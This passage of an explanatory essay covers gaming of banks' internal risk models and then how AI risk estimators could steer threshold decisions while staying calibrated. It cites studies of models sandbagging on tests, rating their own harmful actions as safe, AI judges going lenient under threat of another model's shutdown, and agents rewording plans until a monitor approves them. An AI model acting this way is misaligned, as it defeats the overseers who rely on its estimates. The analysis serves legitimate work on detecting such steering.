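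An accurate model can also lower a bank's capital requirement, and this is the best defense of the system. Suppose a bank gives every company in a portfolio a PD of 1%, which is right on average, and needs 6.56% capital. A better model then shows that half of the companies have a PD of 0.5% and half have a PD of 1.5%. The average hasn't changed, but the requirement falls to 6.23%, about 5% less, because the capital curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. A bank that adopts a machine-learned model could lower its requirement this way without understating its risk.

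However, the formula gives the same saving if the new model's distinctions are random. If every company really has a PD of 1% and the model randomly assigns 0.5% to half of them and 1.5% to the rest, the bank still needs only 6.23%. The average estimate is correct in both cases, so to tell them apart, the bank or its supervisor has to count defaults separately among the companies rated at 0.5% and those rated at 1.5%.

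In Germany, the approved models ranked borrowers better than the models still awaiting approval, but they were worse calibrated, and their estimates were too low.

Banks seeking approval might have been deliberately cautious about loans that did not yet count, which would also make the comparison between two banks lending to the same company misleading. In a 2015 draft of the study, Behn and colleagues replied that such caution would have delayed approval, since a bank had to show that its model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. The models awaiting approval overpredicted slightly in four of the five years, so caution may explain a little of the gap between banks, but it can't explain why the approved models underestimated actual defaults.

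Alternatively, strict rules may have stopped banks from updating approved models when conditions changed. If so, banks with more freedom should have had a smaller mismatch between capital and actual losses. But the mismatch was larger under the advanced version of the rules, in which banks estimate their losses on defaulted loans as well as PDs. This counts against the argument that banks only needed more discretion, though the banks that chose the advanced version may have differed in other ways.

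### Different estimates for the same loan

Syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, allow an even closer comparison because each bank reports its own risk estimate for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other banks in the same syndicate. The result held after they accounted for each bank's usual level of optimism, so it doesn't merely reflect some banks always being optimistic and short of capital.

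The estimates of low-capital banks also explained loan prices less well. If those banks had simply known something good about their borrowers, their estimates should have tracked prices at least as closely as other banks' estimates did. Plosser and Santos had reported in an earlier version that average PDs across whole portfolios differed between banks by as much as one percentage point, the same gap as in the €1 million loan above.

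The two groups of economists disagree about where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was largest for the safest-looking companies, as one would expect from the shape of the capital curve. Plosser and Santos found it larger for big, risky and opaque loans. Some of the difference may come from how they measured it, since an error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to a low PD. Supervisors would also find it hardest to prove an estimate wrong for opaque loans.

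Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is innocent. Firestone and Rezende (*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, 2013) examined syndicated loans at nine large US banks. They found that estimates of the probability of default for the same loan varied substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (*Banking on Disagreement*) attribute such differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives. A supervisor therefore can't infer much from one low estimate. The evidence of gaming is that estimates fall as a bank's need for capital grows, a pattern that is visible only across many loans.

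### Trading risk when capital is scarce

Banks also use their own models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 100. If that figure is right, losses should exceed it two or three times a year. If the true figure is twice the reported one and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the reported figure about 31 times a year. An understated VaR therefore shows up much faster than an understated PD.

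In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks had substantially more of these breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In their first draft, they reported three times as many breaches after a fall of one standard deviation in equity. The published abstract gives no multiple, so that figure is best treated as provisional.

A market crash could produce the same pattern without deliberate under-reporting, because it would reduce banks' equity and also make models fitted to calmer markets out of date. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point at which the Basel rules abruptly change how much a bank can expect to gain from under-reporting. The evidence from that point suggests that the wish to save capital causes at least part of the problem.

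Banks under-reported risk more often when they had larger trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the research, concludes that banks' own risk measures are least informative when accurate measurement matters most. A regulator could offset a constant bias with a fixed safety margin, but with this bias, a margin that was adequate in quiet years would be too small in a crisis.

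### Choosing the model

A bank can report a lower risk estimate without falsifying anything, because the rules permit a range of methods. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected data on the choices banks made in their market risk models, including the simulation method and how many years of past prices to use. Reported risk varied systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported less risk to the regulator but in fact had more.

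Choosing among unbiased models can still produce a biased estimate. Suppose a bank has four defensible models with independent errors, each typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. If the bank always adopts the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about a third too low. A supervisor who examined only the chosen model might find nothing wrong, and would have to know about the three rejected models to detect the bias.

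Changing the model can also have the same effect as raising the limit. In 2012, a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, pushed JPMorgan Chase's investment office over its VaR limit. The bank then switched to a new VaR model, which gave a much lower figure for the portfolio and brought the office back under the limit. Traders kept adding to the positions. The portfolio lost billions of dollars, and the bank went back to the old model.

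If a new model halves the measured risk of every position, traders can hold twice as much without breaching the limit. That may be reasonable if the old model exaggerated the risk. But whoever set the limit chose it with the old model's figures in mind, and traders have most to gain from a new model when they have breached the limit. A bank could run both models on the same cases and adjust the limit to match, as the US heart-risk committees did, and keep the adjusted limit until it has evidence that the old figures were too high.

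### Cut-offs in consumer lending

Lenders to individuals usually apply their own cut-off to a score that another company calculates. A lender that plans to sell the loan may still gain from a score that understates the borrower's risk. Investors who buy thousands of mortgages at once can see each borrower's credit score, but they can't see how carefully the lender checked the borrower's income or asked about job prospects.

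Suppose investors readily buy mortgages from borrowers who score 620 or more on the FICO scale, the most widely used US credit score, and rarely buy those below. Of every 100 applicants who score close to 620, 10 would default. By interviewing applicants carefully, the lender could identify six of those 10 without turning away anyone else. At 619, the lender expects to keep the loan, so it interviews applicants and lends to 94 of them, of whom four (4.3%) default. At 620, it expects to sell the loan, so it skips the interviews and lends to all 100, of whom 10% default. The borrowers with the higher score are the riskier group, although the applicants on each side of the line were almost identical.

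A jump in defaults just above a cut-off would therefore be good evidence that lenders screen less carefully there, but weaker evidence that they do so because they can sell the loans. Lenders might use 620 as a rule of thumb for deciding which applicants to examine more closely, whether or not they plan to sell the loans. One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether the share of loans sold to investors also jumps at 620. If lenders sell loans at 619 and 621 equally often, ease of sale is a less convincing explanation for the difference in screening.

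The same arithmetic shows how a default model can become less accurate once lenders rely on it. A model fitted to the years when lenders interviewed everyone would estimate a default risk of about 4% for a score near 620. If lenders then trust the score enough to stop interviewing, the risk at that score rises to 10%. The model was correct about the past, but the low default rate depended partly on the interviews. Behn and colleagues cite research by Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) on loans sold to investors to make the general point that risk depends on how the people involved behave, and that regulators may find it nearly impossible to track risk as that behavior changes.

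Retraining on newer loans would eventually correct the 4% figure, but defaults take time to appear. Until then, a lender with a 5% limit would approve applicants with twice that risk. Continuing to interview a random sample of applicants would give an earlier warning, because the lender could see how many applicants with passing scores were bad risks.

### Applicants who change the inputs

Borrowers also have a reason to influence the estimate. Some of what they do is welcome. Someone who pays off a debt to raise their score has probably also become less likely to default. But moving the debt to an account that the lender can't see improves the score without changing the risk.

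Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score that corresponds to a 2% default risk, and 250 others, whose real risk is 6%, reach the same score by hiding debts. Together they would produce 35 defaults, a rate of 2.8%. A lender that tolerates 2.5% would keep approving all of them until the defaults showed up in its records.

Once the lender recalibrates, it will estimate the risk at that score as 2.8% and reject the whole group. The estimate is then perfectly calibrated, but the 1,000 applicants who hid nothing are refused loans even though their own risk is below the limit. Recalibration corrects the average without separating the two kinds of applicant. To separate them, the lender would need information that applicants cannot easily change, such as a record of the hidden account from the bank that holds it.

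## When the estimator itself can steer the decision

At the German banks, the people who supplied the estimates benefited when those estimates were low. An AI system could also bias its estimates if its training has left it favoring one decision over another. Estimators are usually checked for calibration, but a well-calibrated estimator can still largely determine the decision.

### A hundred actions

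Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the estimator can tell exactly which. People allow any action with an estimated risk of 10% or less. An honest estimator gives the 80 safe actions 0% and the 20 harmful ones 100%, so 80 actions go ahead and none does harm.

Now suppose the estimator favors letting actions through. Averaged over many batches, it reports 10% for all 80 safe actions and about 8.9 of the harmful ones, and 100% for the rest. Of the 88.9 actions rated at 10%, 8.9 are harmful, which is 10%, and every action rated at 100% is harmful. The estimates are therefore perfectly calibrated, yet about 8.9 harmful actions go ahead.

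Calibration limits the damage. If the estimator added any more harmful actions to that group, more than 10% of it would turn out harmful, and people could see this in the record. But a 10% limit implies that one harm cancels out the good of nine harmless actions, so 8.9 harms cancel out the good of all 80 safe ones and leave people no better off than if they had blocked everything.

An estimator that favors blocking can also get every action blocked by reporting a 20% risk for each one. The table compares the three estimators, all of which are perfectly calibrated.

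| Estimator | Actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed | Good minus harm, in harmless actions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Favors allowing | 88.9 | 8.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Favors blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Steering is even easier when harm is rarer than the limit. If only 8 of the 100 actions were harmful, an estimator could report 8% for all of them, stay calibrated and let every one through. This case is probably more common for AI agents, since most actions they propose are harmless.

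### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the correct verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result.

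With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results then point to guilt for 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts because the chance of guilt in each case is 50%, which is just high enough for her to convict.

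Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this example hold generally. When the judge does what the prosecutor least wants, which here is to acquit, she is certain she is right. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Likewise, among the 100 actions, every blocked one is harmful and every allowed one is right at the risk limit, so a reviewer who looked only at the blocked actions would find no false alarms. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she is right 70% of the time with it and would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone.

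The prosecutor's scheme depends on a commitment to report whatever the investigation finds, and an estimator makes no such commitment. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a calibration test can replace the commitment. In the model, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes a forecast every period, and a decision-maker follows the forecasts as long as past ones match the outcomes. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals that of a prosecutor who can commit. The decision-maker doesn't need to know anything about how the forecaster works.

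The test limits the forecaster to pooling, which means grouping cases with different risks and reporting the group's average risk for each case. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster still passes if it partly mixes the two kinds of day and reports 60% and 40%, but it fails if it exaggerates to 100% and 0%.

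Real calibration tests have to tolerate some error, which gives the forecaster more room to steer the decision. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a forecaster that tries to influence a decision while keeping its calibration error within a set limit. In the 100-action example, tolerating an average error of two percentage points would let through 11.1 harmful actions instead of 8.9. Nobody has to design the pooling by hand, because *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from data which forecasts serve the forecaster best, among those that are right on average for each decision they lead to.

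### What gives it away

Pooling reduces the estimator's discrimination, which worsens its Brier score from 0 to 0.08 in the example. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that people who want to identify expertise should test forecasters by their Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error arbitrarily small.

A score of 0.08 doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though, because an honest estimator that couldn't tell those 8.9 harmful actions from the safe ones would report the same numbers. People can't distinguish withheld knowledge from missing knowledge unless they have some idea of how well the estimator could have done. A second estimator that scores better on the same information would give them that idea.

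The choice of scoring rule matters when comparing forecasters. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is also calibrated by every other bounded proper scoring rule, but that different rules can rank the same two perfectly calibrated forecasters differently.

The other sign is that estimates bunch at the limit. In the example, 89 of the 100 are exactly there. An estimator could spread them out to look more natural, but it would then get fewer harmful actions through. If its estimates for the allowed actions were spread evenly between 0% and 10%, they would average 5%, and a calibrated estimator could slip in only about 4.2 harmful actions.

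Bunching at 10% might also have an innocent cause, such as a habit of giving round numbers. People could check by lowering the limit to 5% without telling the estimator. Honest estimates would still let the same 80 actions through, while the steering estimator's would let none through. Neither sign is equally reliable in every case. For example, when harm is rarer than the limit and the estimator reports 8% for everything, nothing bunches at the limit, and only the Brier score is poor.

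### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather. A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can be badly miscalibrated, because Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. But a forecaster that randomizes can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

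One simple method is to tally how often it has rained after each possible forecast, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Unless one forecast has a perfect record, there will be two neighboring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster picks between those two at random. Rain makes the lower forecast's record worse and the higher one's better, and a dry day does the reverse. If the random choice uses the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel out. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not meteorology, so a good calibration record is weak evidence of skill.

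Jain and Perchet find that a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can still appear credible, but one who knows them can gain more from strategic reports. The best-informed estimators, which people most want to use, therefore have the most room to steer the decision.

### When the decision affects the score

Proper scoring rules should discourage pooling, because honest reports get the best expected score, but this works only if the estimator's training rewards nothing else. Suppose the estimator also gets a small bonus, worth 0.01 Brier points, whenever an action goes ahead. If the threshold is 10% and the true risk is q, reporting 10% instead of q adds (q − 0.1)² to the expected penalty. For any risk below 20%, this increase is smaller than the bonus, so a bonus of one-hundredth of the maximum penalty doubles the effective threshold.

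With a 1% limit, the same bonus would raise the effective threshold to 11%. The Brier score penalizes large misstatements heavily but small ones very little, and a small misstatement is enough to move a case across a nearby limit.

An estimator with no stake in the decision can still gain by steering it if the decision determines which forecasts are scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit this insight to Othman and Sandholm (2010) and illustrate it with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a two-in-three chance of profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. The company pays experts for improving on the current forecast, but can score only the forecast for the option it picks.

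If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert says wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment because it paid for accuracy.

A threshold creates the same problem, because people see outcomes only for the actions they allow. Suppose the risk limit is 10%, and the estimator gets a Brier penalty for allowed actions but none for blocked ones. If an action has a 5% risk, reporting that honestly carries an expected penalty of 0.0475. Reporting 50% gets the action blocked and carries no penalty, so the estimator can minimize its penalty by getting every action blocked.

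Charging the estimator a fixed penalty for each blocked action can overcorrect. With a limit of 10% and a penalty of 0.25, the estimator does better to report 10% than to have the action blocked if the true risk is below 30%, which triples the effective limit. The only penalty that makes the estimator's choices switch at a limit t is t(1 − t), or 0.09 for a 10% limit. If people later raise the limit to 20% but leave the penalty at 0.09, the estimator still does best by getting every action with a risk above 10% blocked, so the decisions stay the same.

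Chen and colleagues show what is needed to make honest estimates the estimator's only best strategy for every option. The decision-maker must give each option some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks, and give more weight to the scores of options that were less likely to be chosen. For example, people could allow one in 20 of the actions above the limit, chosen at random, and count each of those results 20 times. The expected score would then be the same as if they saw every outcome, so the estimator couldn't gain by getting an action blocked. But people would have to allow some actions that they believed were harmful. That may be tolerable when the risk is a mistaken tap on a phone, but nobody would do it when the risk is a pandemic.

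A decision-maker can avoid the random choices by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a set of predictions. Chen and colleagues show that suitable payments can then elicit the option the decision-maker would prefer. The 0.09 penalty works similarly. It puts each action on the right side of the limit, but every report above the limit earns the same penalty, so humans can't tell from those reports how bad the blocked actions are.

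None of this deals with an expert who cares which option is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Boutilier (2012) to compensate such an expert for whatever it loses when the decision goes against it. People would need to know what the expert wants and how strongly, and they are usually unsure of this when the estimator is an AI.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts. The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that it does not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956.

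Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. A forecast is honest here if it is still accurate after people have read it. Their formula for readers' behavior allows three honest forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%.

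The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. But if the AI says that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6%, and the expected penalty is only 0.054. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore inaccurate, and it makes a run very likely. Events with a probability near 0% or 100% are easier to predict, so a forecaster that can push the probability toward either extreme gets a better score, even though no one has given it a reason to harm the bank.

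Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) independently found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that don't.

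Yes-or-no events also have a partial remedy. If the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule whose best reports are as close to honest as anyone likes. They prove that no rule can do this with three or more outcomes. "Harm or no harm" has only two outcomes, but a threshold violates the requirement that the forecast's effect be limited, because moving the estimate from 10% to 10.1% can reverse the decision.

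With a threshold, there may be no honest forecast of whether harm will occur. Suppose an action would do harm 30% of the time and the limit is 10%. If the estimator reports more than 10%, people block the action and the chance of harm is zero. If it reports 10% or less, the action goes ahead and the chance is 30%, so any report would be wrong. People can avoid this by asking for the risk *if* the action goes ahead, which is what they usually mean by a risk estimate. That question has an honest answer, but people can check it only for actions that go ahead, which brings back the problem of the solar and wind forecasts.

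Training could also avoid rewarding an estimator for the effects of its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues found that several training procedures that do this lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts.

### Where low estimates could come from

An AI system's estimates could be too low because it has a goal of its own, because its training rewarded agreeable answers, or because another system is working against it.

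An estimator with a goal of its own would behave like the one in the 100-action example. It might be perfectly calibrated, in which case recalibrating it would achieve nothing. Its estimates would likely depend on where the limit is and whether anyone will act on them, because it gains nothing by skewing an estimate that won't affect a decision. Researchers have reported models that deliberately underperform on some tests, so behavior that depends on the consequences is not purely hypothetical.

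Training that rewards agreeable or permissive answers can bias a model's risk estimates even if the model has no goal of steering the decision. If the people rating its answers disliked being told that their plans were dangerous, the model would learn to give lower risk estimates. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), summarizing earlier research, notes that models adjust their certainty to what an evaluator seems to prefer. Praising caution instead of confident brevity can change how often a model hedges and how often it makes confident mistakes, even on the same task. *BASIL* (2025) measures agreeableness by comparing changes in a model's stated probabilities with the changes that Bayes' rule would require given the new information.

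Grading can create a similar bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests that mark answers only right or wrong reward confident bluffing, and proposes telling models how confident they should be before they answer. Such a bias shows up as miscalibration. People can correct it if it is fairly constant, but this is harder if it varies with what each user seems to want.

Another system can exploit an estimator even if the estimator is honest. Suppose the estimator mistakenly rates a harmful plan below the limit 1% of the time, depending on the wording. An agent that tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards it for finishing tasks will favor whatever wording gets approval. The estimator could be well calibrated on ordinary plans and still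 badly wrong about the ones this agent submits, so people would have to check the estimator's accuracy separately for each source of plans.

### What language models do when the stakes change

The most direct test of stated probabilities found almost no shading. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult questions and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. A right answer earned one point, and declining to answer earned zero. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only if the model is at least 99% confident. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, and they kept answering nearly every question. This also casts doubt on the proposal to state confidence targets in the instructions, since these models mostly ignored the stakes they were told about.

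When Wang and colleagues applied the correct cut-off to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models they tested on the hardest questions lost fewer points. This is a good argument for having a fixed rule, rather than the model, apply the threshold. But stable estimates can still be inaccurate. GPT-5-mini's confidence on those questions differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. The penalties also applied only to the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an estimate decides whether someone else's action goes ahead.

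In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models leave out of their estimates. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information the model had, adding the decision would not improve predictions of who was ill.

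Adding the decision improved prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, according to one statistical test. On a second measure, it reduced the prediction error by 15% for Llama and by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, though for some combinations it made no difference. Recalibrating the probabilities did not eliminate this improvement. Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 that squared error would determine their score changed their estimates no more than repeating the question did.

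Gaps like these probably come more from clumsy reporting than from strategy. Yamin and colleagues point out that their test could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model. The steering estimator from the 100-action example would fail the test if its separate decisions revealed which actions were harmful, but it would pass if it based those decisions on its pooled estimates.

Risk ratings are less stable than probabilities when a model judges its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and in a follow-up, after the model had apparently just taken the action. Models often rated an action as less risky in the follow-up. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 in the follow-up. Reversals in the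 other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, and weak or absent for actions by other models or people. Telling a model that it had written the action did not produce the bias. A developer who chose a threshold by testing the estimator on a fixed set of examples could therefore set it much too high for an agent that checks its own actions. These results can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal. A model trained to continue conversations consistently might rate its last step as safe for the same reason that it took that step.

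Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told AI judges what would happen to the model whose answers they were judging. Three judges labeled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, first without this information and then after reading that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wide release. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The average change on the two safety benchmarks was 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the consequence. Only one judge showed its written reasoning, which never mentioned the consequences.

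Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, the share labeled unsafe fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The judges were more lenient on average under all three consequences. This fits a bias in favor of the model under review, since leniency helps it in each case, but it also fits judges that become milder whenever the instructions mention an important evaluation. Gupta and colleagues did not include an equally long sentence that mentioned no consequences, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They also recorded verdicts rather than probabilities, so a judge could have lowered its risk estimate without changing its label, or changed its label because of a tiny shift near its cut-off.

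Models respond strongly to incentives when they are told the payoff of each possible report. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of possible reports about what had influenced an answer. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, they overwhelmingly hid the influences under an audit rule that rewarded hiding them, and overwhelmingly chose the truthful report when the chance of an audit did not depend on the report. When they had only a description of the rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often.

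The flat confidence that Wang and colleagues observed may therefore depend partly on how well models can work out which report benefits them most. All four teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable estimator might need less help finding that report.

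## Language models as risk estimators and how to train their calibration

A language model can give poor risk estimates even when it has no incentive to distort them. It produces text, so people have to choose a method for getting a probability from it, and different methods can give quite different numbers for the same case.

### Four ways to get a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If people ask whether an action would cause harm and accept only "yes" or "no", they can read off the probability of "yes". Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did this with two open models, discarding every token that wasn't a permitted answer and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. This method takes little compute and gives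 fine-grained numbers. But the number is the chance that the model will write "yes", which need not equal the chance of harm. Written reasoning also inflates the number, because the model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it gives one.

People can instead ask the model to state a number, such as 3%. Stated numbers tend to be coarse. If a model only ever writes 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, raising the limit from 1% to 4% changes nothing. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that, for predictions of death in hospital, stated numbers distinguished between patients less well than token probabilities did. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found that predictions of death in intensive care varied substantially with the prompt, so rewriting the instructions can accidentally change the effective threshold.

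Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. The count measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Sampling makes more sense when the event is the model's own behavior. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the chance that a half-written answer will turn out unsafe by having the model finish it many times and taking the share of endings that a judge labels unsafe. Even then, rare events take too many samples, just as very low limits take too many trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too rare to estimate by plain sampling.

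Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a small classifier, called a probe, on it. A probe may pick up information that the model doesn't write down, but it learns from labeled examples and may not work on cases unlike those examples. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) warns against reading such a signal as a probability of failure before calibrating it to the agent's setting.

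Some developers now train "decision models" that output probabilities instead of text. Much of the recent evidence concerns Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe.

### What later training did to calibration

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether proposed answers were true, and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early history, in which models were partly calibrated about their answers and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that they became less so after training on human preferences.

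Training that rewards only right answers can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model samples its answer using those probabilities, it is right 52% of the time. If it always chooses the first option, it is right 60% of the time, so the reward pushes the probability it assigns to that option toward 100%.

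In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions for which some of the evidence was often missing. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.5). On average, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 37 percentage points, the same gap it would have if it claimed 100% confidence every time.

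The problem persists in more recent models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that on prediction markets the reasoning versions of leading models had larger calibration errors, because long deliberation raised their confidence without adding evidence. A partial workaround is to have the model state a number. According to Damani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human preferences were better calibrated when they stated a number than when people read off their token probabilities. Stated numbers can therefore be better for calibration but worse for ranking.

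### How well calibrated current models are

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort estimates into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap between the average estimate and the observed frequency in each band. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. An ECE of 0.10 means the estimates are off by about ten percentage points on average.

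The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records. However, that comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters did better than a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

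Those scores combine calibration with discrimination, and the results for calibration alone are less impressive. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the best-calibrated system was an open Qwen model that the researchers had trained to search for evidence before forecasting. Its expected calibration error was 0.128, and Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models in the comparison did worse.

Models can be much further off about their own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open geometry conjectures that the model had picked itself. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Estimating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score. Still, about 71% of the time, a conjecture it solved had a higher estimate than one it didn't, so the estimates were useful for deciding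 which problems to try first.

A risk estimate is also unusual among forecasts because it is conditional on the action going ahead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the types of question on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters' performance holds up.

In medical studies, language models' calibration errors vary in both size and direction. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on depression screening. By its calibration figures, students to whom Gemini assigned a 10% risk had a true risk of about 3%. An ordinary logistic regression in the same study was just as far off, so the problem isn't unique to language models. For heart disease, the errors were mostly underestimates. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular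 risk stratification*, 10 of 11 models put patients in too low a risk category more often than too high a one. All 11 extracted the risk factors from the written case almost perfectly, which suggests having the model read the record and ordinary software calculate the risk. For cancer survival, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found statistically significant miscalibration in most of the combinations of model, cancer and patient group it tested.

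A language model can also appear to outperform doctors only because it uses a different threshold. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model missed fewer patients who went on to develop the complication, but only because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall. It didn't rank patients by risk any better than the specialists, who could have achieved the same result by being more cautious.

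### One model, several calibration errors

Guo and colleagues ran the test closest to judging an AI agent's actions. They asked Jev whether models had misbehaved in ten ways, including deceiving users, obeying instructions hidden in a web page or document, and exploiting flaws in their reward. With all the benchmarks pooled, Jev's ECE was 0.047. Within a typical single benchmark it was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 that chance alone would produce in samples of that size. The pooled figure was lower because Jev's average estimate was too high for some kinds of misbehavior and too low for others, and these errors canceled out.

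Three other studies measured Jev on quite different questions. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a broad benchmark of 10,938 questions. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) used problems that require explicit computation. Zając and Dyrek (*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, 2026) asked Jev every Friday whether the Nasdaq-100 stock index would be lower four weeks later.

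| Questions put to Jev | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|
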